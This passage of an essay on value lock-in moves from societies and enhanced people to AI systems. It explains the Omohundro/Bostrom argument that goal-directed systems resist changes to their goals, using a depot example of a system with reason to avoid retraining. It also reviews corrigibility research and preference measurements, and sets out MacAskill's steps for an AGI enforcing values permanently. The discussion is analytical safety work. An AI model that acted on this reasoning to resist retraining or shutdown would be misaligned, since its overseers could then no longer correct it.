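The gap between generations could also become a gap between groups. Brennan considers the worry that radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and might then feel entitled to use them in medical experiments. He replies that those with the newest enhancement would be only moderately ahead of the people around them. This reply works for families that have kept up, but not for families that refused at the beginning and stayed at 0, whose descendants would live alongside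 people at 10. Those descendants would be most at risk from the change, and the only people who still judged it by the first generation's standards.

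## When a society's values become fixed

The families who stayed at 0 on Leah's scale would still judge everyone else by the first generation's standards. They could argue with their enhanced neighbours, outvote them if they were in the majority, or found their own town. But none of this would help if the enhanced people had made sure that their values would govern the country for ever. Writers about the distant future call this value lock-in.

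### What value lock-in means

Value lock-in is a main concern of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares the present with the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when Confucians, Legalists and others competed for influence. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes a passage in which he says that no moral worldview has yet won today's worldwide competition, but that new technology could end the competition.

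The EA Forum wiki entry *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill thinks that focusing on whether people can leave such a state misses some of the central cases. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he points out that powerful people might be quite able to change their views and their society but never do so. Ruth is in a similar position with her switch.

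MacAskill prefers a definition from *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.) On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two conditions hold:

1. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
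2. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

If six ideologies could each have won a world war, and two of them share power afterwards, then under this definition the war has locked in values, even if the two compete for centuries. Lock-in in this sense limits which possibilities remain open, but values can still change within those limits. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, describes lock-in more simply, as civilisation reaching a condition that it will almost certainly never leave, or entering that condition's "basin of attraction". This is the set of all starting points that lead to the same end, like the slopes that drain into one lake.

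### Approval and enforcement

All these definitions apply whether people love or hate the values. Rational irreversibility, by contrast, depends on the judgement of the people who have changed. It also requires a change, whereas lock-in can preserve values that people have always held.

| | Lasts because people approve | Lasts because someone or something enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Values have changed | A town loses its prejudice against another faith and does not want it back | Elizabeth I outlaws the Catholic Mass and penalises people who stay away from Anglican services |
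| Values have not changed | A believer alters himself so that he will not lose his faith, and never undoes it | AI systems go on enforcing a treaty that both countries have come to regret |

Only the town's change is rationally irreversible. Elizabeth's Catholic subjects had plenty of reason to bring back the Mass but lacked the power. The treaty comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think advanced AI could enforce agreements indefinitely. The two countries would be in the opposite position to Ruth, because they would have good reason to go back but no way to do it.

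A society can come to approve of a change in values that was first forced on it. Many descendants of Elizabeth I's Catholic subjects grew up as Anglicans and would have objected to restoring the Mass.

### The believer who alters himself

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that advances in neuroscience, psychology or brain–computer interfaces could let a religious believer make it much harder to change his mind about his faith. He might then never undo the alteration, and he might also alter his children's beliefs. MacAskill's essay describes a zealot who makes himself so certain that no evidence could rationally change his mind. It adds that ordinary people might face strong social pressure to do something similar, for example by giving themselves an unshakeable horror of opinions their community condemns.

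The believer goes further than Agar's advice to put present values first. Ruth can refuse the implant tonight and still listen to an argument for it tomorrow, but the believer has made sure that no argument for change will persuade him. If he used to care whether his faith was true, and not only how strongly he held it, he has given up something he valued. The alteration could then be a mistake by his earlier standards, even though he still believes everything he believed before.

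Whether he could rationally reverse the alteration depends on how it works. If it makes him want to obey his religious teacher and want to keep that desire, he approves of his condition and has no reason to change it. If it leaves him wanting to think freely but suppresses each doubt as it arises, he is enforcing his faith on himself, and he may have good reason to want to undo the alteration.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who protects his values by choosing never to learn what is morally valuable, in case the knowledge changes what he wants. His refusal would affect everyone he ruled.

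### An island and its bridge

Blackford sees a parallel between people like Ruth and whole societies. A country might adopt a policy with consequences that its citizens would not have welcomed if they had foreseen them. The citizens might later welcome those consequences because the policy gave them new standards.

For example, an island of 1,000 voters has always depended on a ferry. The islanders build a bridge to reach the mainland hospital more quickly. Fifty years later most of them work on the mainland, lock their doors and hardly know their neighbours. The people who voted for the bridge would have been appalled, but most islanders now enjoy their privacy and think the old life was poor and nosy. They could close the bridge with one vote and a gate. The argument about reversal would apply to them as follows:

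1. The bridge replaces the islanders' earlier standards with later ones.
2. After that, the weight of any reason for closing the bridge depends on the standards the islanders then have.
3. Those standards rank life with the bridge above life without it.
4. So the islanders have no sufficient reason to close it, even though closing it would be easy.

The first premise can be true of the island without being true of any islander, because in fifty years many of the original voters will have died without changing their minds, and their children may never have held the earlier standards. The second premise is plausible for each living voter, but the islanders as a group may not have one set of standards for it to refer to. The third premise is false of anyone who still wishes the bridge had never opened.

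### Children, dissenters and neighbours

Ruth will be the only judge of her switch for as long as she lives, but new people will keep arriving who can judge the bridge. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. He wonders whether moral progress also needs new people who learn their values without too much pressure from their elders. Islanders born after the bridge was built might find their parents' privacy lonely and vote to close the bridge. But they will be the first who don't remember the ferry, so they might look for company in other ways.

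Some older islanders will still prefer the ferry. If Ruth's earlier standards survive at all, they only weakly influence her present judgement. But an eighty-year-old woman who hates the bridge can hold those standards fully and tell her grandchildren what they have missed. Blackford thinks that some clashes of values within modern societies are fundamental and permanent, so there may always be people like her.

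Rulers have often removed dissenters by force. MacAskill gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which aimed to eradicate the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Later generations could sincerely approve of their church without ever meeting a Cathar. The change lasted mainly because its opponents were dead, but anyone who counted only the opinions of these later generations would conclude that it lasted because people approved of it.

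Comparison with neighbouring societies can also help. Blackford notes that some societies can learn by watching others that have gone further, though those furthest ahead have no such example. If the bridge has made asthma more common, the islanders can discover this by comparing themselves with an island that kept its ferry, and they will object to it by either set of standards. But if the islands differ only in what people value, the islanders may pity the people on the other island and see no reason to reverse the change.

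Such comparisons may be getting harder to make. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, reports his view that today's world monoculture is a historical anomaly. But keeping many independent societies can also mean war. In reply to MacAskill's praise of the Hundred Schools, Crooked Timber notes that the era is also called the Warring States period.

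### Nobody decides for the whole island

Even if every islander's standards are clear, it may not be clear whether the island has sufficient reason to close the bridge. Suppose 600 voters think the bridge has made life 10 points better and 400 think it has made life 40 points worse. A majority would vote to keep it. But if the scores are comparable, the gains total 6,000 points and the losses 16,000, which favours closing it. The argument about reversal gives no way to choose between voting and adding up scores, because Ruth's case did not require combining different people's judgements.

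Majorities can also go round in circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Imagine that the islanders divide equally among these three rankings:

| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Commuters | Toll bridge, free bridge, ferry |
| Shopkeepers | Free bridge, ferry, toll bridge |
| Fishermen | Ferry, toll bridge, free bridge |

Two thirds of them would replace the ferry with a free bridge, two thirds would then put a toll on the bridge, and two thirds would then bring back the ferry. The island would be back where it started without anyone having changed their mind. Leah could never have returned to 0 through steps she approved of, but a divided society can sometimes return to its starting point through steps that a majority approves.

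The argument therefore applies to a society only if nearly everyone approves of the change and will go on approving of it, and few countries meet that condition for long.

### How rulers could make their values last

New technology could make a country much more like a single person. MacAskill's essay explains how a dominant world power could use an AGI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains the AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
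2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can get rid of it by destroying one.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

He compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

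MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship could keep its society's values fixed without enforcement. In *The Handmaid's Tale*, much of the population secretly hates the regime, but a government that could design people's preferences would have no secret opponents and no need to watch anyone. Its citizens would approve of it freely, in the sense that nobody threatened them, but their designers would have ruled out any other opinion before they were born.

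Each of the obstacles on the island would then disappear. Designed children would not look at their parents' values afresh or become dissenters. A world government would have no neighbours. If a dictator could live forever, he could be the only judge whose opinion mattered. *What is lock in* reports Riedel's earlier definition, which describes a similar case in which an AGI with unchanging values is the single highest decision-maker in the world.

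Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can almost certainly stay in power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period had a 95 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing ten periods, or 10,230 years. Leaders who had to renew their hold every 10 years at the same odds would have almost no chance of lasting that long, because they would need to succeed 1,023 times in a row. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether each period of power can secure a longer one.

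In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that rulers could keep a society's values fixed. He points out that living for a very long time does not keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software does not age as people do, but programmers keep altering it, and it stops working as the systems around it change. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires some power to take over the world while keeping its own values fixed, and that this seems possible only if a single AI improves itself extremely fast. He is sceptical of that scenario.

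MacAskill's later essay answers part of this objection, since reloading the original AGI is meant to catch the changes Hanson expects. But nobody has preserved a government this way. History shows that many rulers want their values to last, but it is much weaker evidence that they could succeed. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* takes lock-in seriously but calls its author's own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The claim in *Beyond Existential Risk* that lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction is an informed guess.

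### The case for worrying about drift

If earlier generations could have locked in their values, they might have kept many of the sexual taboos and reasons for war that Blackford is glad to have lost. This is the obvious argument for letting values change. But Hanson thinks present values are changing in a dangerous way.

*Old Folks See Culture Change*, also on his blog, begins with a thought much like Agar's. People can repair damaged memories or beliefs through further experience, but if their deepest values change, they will not want to change them back. He therefore finds it understandable that individuals guard their values, and strange that societies do not. The United States resists even a switch to metric units, yet in his lifetime he has seen religion, patriotism and militarism decline, acceptance of homosexuality grow, and parents come under pressure to give their children far more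 attention. Nobody was in charge of choosing these changes or checking the results.

He calls this drift because he thinks culture is now changing with nothing to guide it. Most possible cultures would work badly, he argues, and today's societies started from one that worked well because strong selection had removed those that did not, centuries ago. People now copy the values of whoever has prestige, which moves their culture quickly away from that starting point and will probably make it work worse.

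One reply is that people do have reasons for some of the changes. Hanson says that his generation already knew the arguments for the new values and had rejected them. Their rejection does not show that the arguments were bad, since people can reject a good argument for a long time if accepting it would leave them worse off.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what "working well" means. Selection favours cultures that survive and spread, and a culture can do both by conquering its neighbours and keeping slaves. Hanson quotes a similar point from MacAskill's book, that a society's higher birth rate or faster growth does not show that it is morally better. Still, survival has the advantage, as a test, of not depending on anyone's later approval. If the islanders were so happy with their privacy that they stopped having children, their society would die out even though they approved of it.

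### Which to fear more

MacAskill thinks the greater danger is that values become fixed before people have had time to improve them. He would like humanity to make as much moral progress as possible first, and he accepts that this would require fixing a few institutions to keep everything else open. He also sees why people in power will be tempted to fix more than that. It can seem reckless to leave a good society's values unprotected when fascists might take over later, but fascists could make the same argument for protecting their own values from liberals.

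Hanson fears a central power that limits competition between values more than he fears the competition itself. He argues that a power strong enough to limit this competition would also be strong enough to fix values, and would probably do so much faster than competition would. So although he worries about drift, he does not propose to stop it by decree. He agrees with MacAskill that there should be more experiments with policies and institutions, which would at least let people compare their society with others.

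*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example that compares a permanent loss of value with a risk of extinction. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would also reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a future in which people survive without the government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, so refusing is better.

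The result depends on who estimates the 5 per cent. People who grew up under the world government might value order more than diversity and rate their future at 110. If their opinion decided the result, a government could justify itself by teaching its citizens to approve of it. Yet if Agar is right that there is no objective standpoint for comparing such lives, the people deciding now can't say that those citizens would be mistaken. They can say only that the future those citizens welcome is worse by present standards.

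## Whether the argument applies to AI systems

A ruler who used an AGI to enforce a constitution forever would be relying on the AGI to keep its own goal. But an AI system's goals might change, as people's standards do. One question is whether the system would have reason to resist or undo such a change. Another is whether the people who run the system would still want to change it, since they may be able to do so whatever its goals are.

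### Why a system might keep its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI system with goals would tend to protect them from change. Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has four steps:

1. The system ranks possible futures by its present goal.
2. In the future, it will act on whatever goal it has then.
3. If its goal changed, its later actions would probably serve the present goal less well.
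4. So, by its present goal, it has a reason to prevent the change.

Suppose a system schedules lorries for a parcel depot, and its goal is to deliver as many parcels on time as it can. The managers plan to retrain it to maximise the number of parcels delivered on time minus the number of litres of fuel used.

| | Goal stays the same | Goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered on time | 1,000 | 900 |
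| Litres of fuel burned | 300 | 100 |
| Score by the old goal | 1,000 | 900 |
| Score by the new goal | 700 | 800 |

The system has a reason to avoid the retraining beforehand and a reason to keep the new goal afterwards. If the managers left the decision to the system, the change would be rationally irreversible, like Ruth's.

The first step works differently for a person than for the depot system. Agar recommends that Ruth judge by her present values, and Pettigrew can disagree because Ruth is able to give her later standards some weight. The depot system can judge only by its present goal, so the priority of present values is part of its design rather than advice. The second step is true of both Ruth and the system.

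The depot system and Ruth differ more at the third step. The system's goal is worth keeping only as a means of getting parcels delivered, so if another system took over the lorries and did equally well, nothing would be lost by changing the first system's goal. Ruth wants to go on loving her husband herself, and it would not console her to hear that another woman was going to love him in her place.

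The last step has exceptions in both cases. Giang's present values favoured becoming less serious, and a system whose goal was to do whatever the managers currently want would lose nothing when they changed their minds. Bostrom also allows that a system might alter its goals to win other people's cooperation. A reason to resist can also be too weak to act on. If fighting the retraining left the depot system 200 parcels worse off, accepting would serve its old goal better.

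### Building a system that accepts correction

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for a system's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. They wanted a design for which the argument's fourth step would fail, and they used a shutdown button as their example. A system that scores more by working than by shutting down has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, while one that scores more by shutting down has a reason to press it itself. Making the two scores equal removes both reasons, but it also leaves the system with no reason to keep the button working. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

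*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. For each possible action, the system predicts the reward it would receive if it could also block all future changes to its goal without losing any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction, looking no further ahead than the present step. Actually blocking a change can't raise the prediction, which already assumes that the change is blocked. Hudson tested the method in simple simulated grids and on language models. The language models behaved corrigibly when he applied the method through their written instructions, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence about goals acquired in training.

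A corrigible Ruth would use her switch whenever the surgeon asked, even if she thought her old life much worse. Few people would want to be like that. Corrigibility may be a virtue in a machine, but how much good it does depends on the judgement of whoever is asking.

### Measuring what models choose

The goal-preservation argument is about systems that rank futures consistently, and language models might not. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rankings in 23 models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". A model saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the events because some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference.

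They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because answers vary, the utility of an outcome *x* is a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also went round in circles less often, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in under 1 per cent of sampled triples.

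To test corrigibility, Mazeika and colleagues added "reversal outcomes" to the list of outcomes the model compares. Each describes a future in which the model's preference between two outcomes has flipped. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the utilities the model currently gives those two outcomes, so a flip between saving a child and receiving a kayak would be more severe than a flip between two gifts of nearly equal utility. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of the reversals and the utility the model gives them. A low score means that the model tends to give more severe reversals lower utility.

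The score fell as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning but caution that it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The score also doesn't measure a model's overall aversion to being changed. If a model assigns utilities of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 to three reversals with severities of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between severity and utility is about −0.98. Adding 10 to every utility would leave the correlation unchanged, although the model might then rate all three reversals above nearly everything else on the list. A model that gave every reversal a very low, nearly equal utility could score close to zero and look more corrigible.

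A decent person would probably get a low score too, because most people would sooner come to prefer tea to coffee than cruelty to kindness. A falling score may therefore partly reflect firmer preferences, including good ones. The fall would still be a risk, because corrigibility is supposed to hold even when the system thinks the correction is a serious mistake, in case the system is wrong.

### What later studies found

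Several later studies test whether these rankings are real and whether they matter. The claim that they are real has held up fairly well. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Some preferences are hard to trace to training. For example, models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

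Whether the rankings motivate anything is much more doubtful. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the A-or-B procedure on seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for checking. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for. Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

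The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other situations. The largest models studied by Mazeika and colleagues gave their highest-ranked answer to more than 60 per cent of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. That is closer to evidence of a motive, but naming a favourite painting is much more like picking "A" or "B" than writing a better essay is. The null result is also limited, because a system could write equally good essays for any sponsor and still turn down retraining if someone gave it the choice.

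*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives another reason to distrust models' answers about hypothetical futures. It reports that preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results described their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. The same doubt applies to the corrigibility score, which is based on stated preferences.

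*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs. They were present from the first revision and in some cases survived more than 100 further ones. This persistence would follow from the goal-preservation argument, but it would also follow from a habit of writing the same words. GPT-4o kept the vocabulary through more than 100 revisions that a blind judge could not tell from the versions before them.

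There is now good evidence that models choose consistently, and more consistently as they improve, but this line of work offers only weak evidence that they would act to protect their preferences. The evidence for the fall in the corrigibility score still comes mainly from the 2025 measurement, which used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 that developers have since far surpassed.

### Retraining from outside

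Ruth controls her own switch, and nobody else may use it without her consent. A language model's developers, by contrast, can retrain it regardless of what it would choose. If they have kept the file of an earlier version, they can also run that version again exactly as it was.

Mazeika and colleagues showed how easily outsiders can change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with six imaginary voters per question whose ages, jobs and incomes came from United States census data. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the assembly's votes. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of test questions before the training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. The training did not take into account whether the model would have endorsed the reversals.

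This is like Helen dissolving the tablet in Simon's coffee, because the model returns to its earlier goals without having a reason to. A change in an AI system's goals can therefore be rationally irreversible by the system's own standards but easy for its developers to undo, if they want to and the system can't stop them.

People who could restore an AI system's earlier values might not want to. Suppose a company retrains its office assistant to be more encouraging. The staff draft everything with it, and after three years the managers consider bringing back the older, blunter version. They still have the file and could restore it in an hour. But they have come to think of blunt criticism as bad manners, partly because they have read so little of it, so they leave the assistant alone. Here the argument about reversal applies to the managers, and it doesn't depend on the model's own preferences.

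AI systems can influence what people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most of this evidence concerns opinions and factual beliefs, not standards.

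### Assistants that learn from the past

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, worry less that AI will give people new values than that it will hold them to old ones. In their mathematical model, every person has an assistant. Separate lists of numbers represent the person's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would serve the person best in the present environment. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate slightly towards the person's current values. The person learns from the environment and from neighbours, but the assistant also pulls the person's values back towards its estimate, which is always slightly out of date.

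If the environment changes at a steady rate, a single user ends up behind it by

rate of change × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture, and *w* is how fast the person learns from the environment. Tomašev and colleagues use *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05 as their default values. With these, the equations for one user give the following results:

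| Pull of the assistant (*α*) | How far the user lags behind steady change | Time to close half the gap after one sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | about 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | about 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | about 80 steps |

The user gets little warning that she is falling behind the world. In the model, she relies on the assistant less if its picture of her seems wrong, but under steady change the gap between her and that picture doesn't depend on *α*. At the default settings, she would use the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time whether she was 40 or 120 steps behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery from the assistant makes the trap harder to escape, because the user then notices even less of the gap.

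The trap can also slow institutions that follow public opinion. Suppose they adjust to people's values as fast as people adjust to the environment. Without any pull from the assistants, the environment would then change at half the speed it would on its own. With a pull of 0.1 it would change at a third of that speed, and with a pull of 0.5 at a seventh.

Tomašev and colleagues call the result value lock-in, which is too strong a term for some of what they found. In one simulation, a large shock arrives at step 30, and users with a pull of 0.5 seem stuck until the simulation ends at step 150. But in the equations for a single user, she always catches up eventually if the environment then stays still, because the assistant keeps learning from her. She stays behind for good only if the environment keeps moving.

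A more basic objection is that the model treats the environment as the standard and counts every departure from it as a loss. As Tomašev and colleagues admit, this does not distinguish good change from harmful change, and an assistant that held people to their past values might protect them if a society began to abandon human rights. After her operation, Ruth could use such an assistant to keep a record of what she had cared about and keep drawing her back towards it, as her earlier self might have wanted.

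They also connect their result with Pettigrew's view that a person's past, present and future selves should all have some weight. They argue that an assistant that learns only from records of what someone used to want gives all the weight to her past selves. They suggest that assistants should influence users less and update faster when users are struggling to adapt. This works well in the model, but a real assistant would first have to determine whether its user was failing to adapt or had good reason not to, which nobody can tell from a list of numbers.

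### Whether updating is enough

Faster updating does not satisfy Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a philosophical argument that includes no experiment of its own. Spizzirri thinks that any fixed statement of human values will fail as AI systems become more capable, whether developers write it as a list of principles or train a system to predict people's preferences. He gives three grounds:

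- Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no common scale ranks them.
- A powerful system changes the world, and with it the meaning of the words in which people stated their values.

He illustrates the last point with consent. Developers might train an assistant to get a user's approval before doing anything important. Years later, the user approves nearly everything because she has grown fond of the assistant. The assistant still meets the requirement as written, but her approval no longer protects her as it was meant to.

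For Spizzirri, the trouble begins at "closure", when a statement of values stops responding to the process it governs. He agrees that retraining the system regularly helps, but he calls each retraining a new closure, since the system then pursues a fixed target until the next one. He would prefer a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, along with the concepts it uses to understand them. He accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible, and that his argument doesn't prove that every fixed approach must fail.

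He underrates the value of a fixed target as a basis for comparison. The office managers can compare their encouraging assistant with the old version only because the old version has stayed the same. If it had kept developing alongside the staff, it would have adopted their new dislike of criticism, and the managers would have nothing left to compare. Openness to correction is useful only if some of the people correcting the system have standards that it has not already shaped.

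### A loop between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model learns from people who are learning from it. For example, a man might tell a chatbot he thinks a shrinking population would be a good thing. The chatbot learns his opinion along with many others and later repeats it to him. He takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, and the chatbot then learns from his increased confidence, so each counts the same evidence twice.

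They turn this into a model in which people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives new but imprecise measurements of it. The people don't talk to one another, but each tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports back. There are *n* people, *a* is how far the AI trusts each person, and *b* is how far each person trusts the AI. The group's beliefs settle on the true number if *nab* is below 1, but if it is above 1, the group almost certainly becomes confident of a wrong number, however many new measurements arrive.

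With 100 people, the threshold is easy to cross. The group finds the truth if the AI and the people give each other's beliefs 9 per cent of full weight, which makes *nab* 0.81, but not if they give them 11 per cent, which makes it 1.21. Qiu and colleagues note that having millions of users does not automatically mean crossing the threshold, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The model also leaves out people's ability to check facts elsewhere.

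The model is about beliefs that can be true or false. If Agar is right that there is no objective ranking of lives, a group that converges on one set of standards hasn't missed a correct answer, but it has still lost the dissenters who might have given it a reason to return to its earlier standards.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words, with 100 artificial people who held opinions from an online debating forum and consulted an artificial expert that only combined their beliefs. On each of four topics, opinion moved towards one extreme. In the run about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions began in two camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. But the same small language model played all the people and the expert, so the model's biases may have produced some of the agreement.

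Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They picked out the concepts in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The clearest result was that, on the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three points they could study where a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

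Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot also may not reflect what they value. A woman who stops asking it about religion may have lost interest in the subject, or she may prefer her priest's answers. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask her what she cares about before she starts using the chatbot and again some years later. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials with human subjects and think the companies that run chatbots are well placed to conduct them.

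## Keeping a way back when the judge may change

Ruth's surgeon might tell her that the implant is a fairly safe choice because she can always switch it off. Advice like this is usually sound. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and two papers from 1974 showed that people who ignore it can make permanent decisions too readily.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the argument in a simple model. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. She doesn't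 yet know what the land will be worth in the second period, but she will find out when it begins. The option value of leaving the land alone for now is

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where *P* and *D* are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E averages over what might happen. The first part is what she can expect if she waits, learns and then picks the better use. The second is what she can expect if she picks a use now from the averages alone. The difference is never negative.

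Suppose a forest will be worth either 100 or 20 if it is still standing, with equal chances, and the land would be worth 50 as a car park (the figures are invented). The forest is worth 60 on average, which is more than the car park. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and replace it with the car park if it is worth 20, so she can expect 75. The extra 15 is the option value. If building now also brought an immediate gain of 20, a planner who used only averages would compare 70 with 60 and build, when she should compare 70 with 75 and wait.

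This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. But as the OECD explains, uncertainty and permanence give no reason to delay unless there is also a chance to gather new information.

### The same judge twice

Fisher's planner learns more about the forest, but she wants the same things from it in both periods. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, complained that earlier work on option value ignored how later generations might value nature quite differently. Later generations might care about it more than people do now, or they might live in a more artificial world and like it.

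In their model, a society gradually uses up a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, the satisfaction people get from using it will rise or fall by a certain proportion. If a rise of half and a fall of half are equally likely, the society should use the oil exactly as fast as if preferences were never going to change. Uncertainty about later preferences gives it an extra reason to conserve only if preferences are more likely to strengthen than to weaken, or would strengthen by more than they would weaken.

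Beltratti and colleagues assume that today's planners want to respect whatever later people turn out to prefer. Someone who puts present values first, as Agar recommends, may do better to close a choice than to leave it open, because later people may decide by different standards. If the later planners have come to dislike trees, they will fell the forest even if it is worth 100 by her standards. Leaving the choice to them is then worth 50 to her, while protecting the forest for ever would have been worth 60.

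### A switch that works and stays unused

Suppose Ruth is unsure how enhancement will turn out. By her present standards, it is equally likely to make her life 50 points better or 60 points worse, and undoing a bad result would leave her 5 points worse off than she is now. If she always undoes a bad result, she gains 50 half the time and loses 5 the other half, so the operation has an expected value of 22.5. But if a bad result also removes her wish to undo it, she loses the full 60 even though the switch still works, and the expected value is −5.

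If she undoes a bad result with probability *q*, the expected value is −5 + 27.5*q*:

| Chance that she undoes a bad result (*q*) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −2.25 |
| About 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 22.5 |

So the operation is worthwhile for Ruth even if her chance of going back is only a little better than one in six, provided that all bad results are equally bad and equally likely to be undone.

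They probably aren't. Suppose that half the bad results are headaches, with a value of −20, and the other half are a loss of love for her husband, with a value of −100. The average is still −60. If she always uses her switch to undo the headaches but never the loss of love, *q* is 0.5, yet the expected value is −1.25 rather than 8.75.

A safeguard can also undo good results. If it does so with probability *r*, the expected value becomes −5 + 27.5(*q* − *r*). For a device that returned Ruth to her old life whatever happened, *q* and *r* would both be 1, and the expected value would be −5, the same as with no way back. She needs a safeguard that is more likely to reverse a bad change than a good one.

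### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs to be released. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise has others hold him to an earlier decision. This can work even if he stops caring about promises, whereas Simon's promise to Helen depended on his still caring about them.

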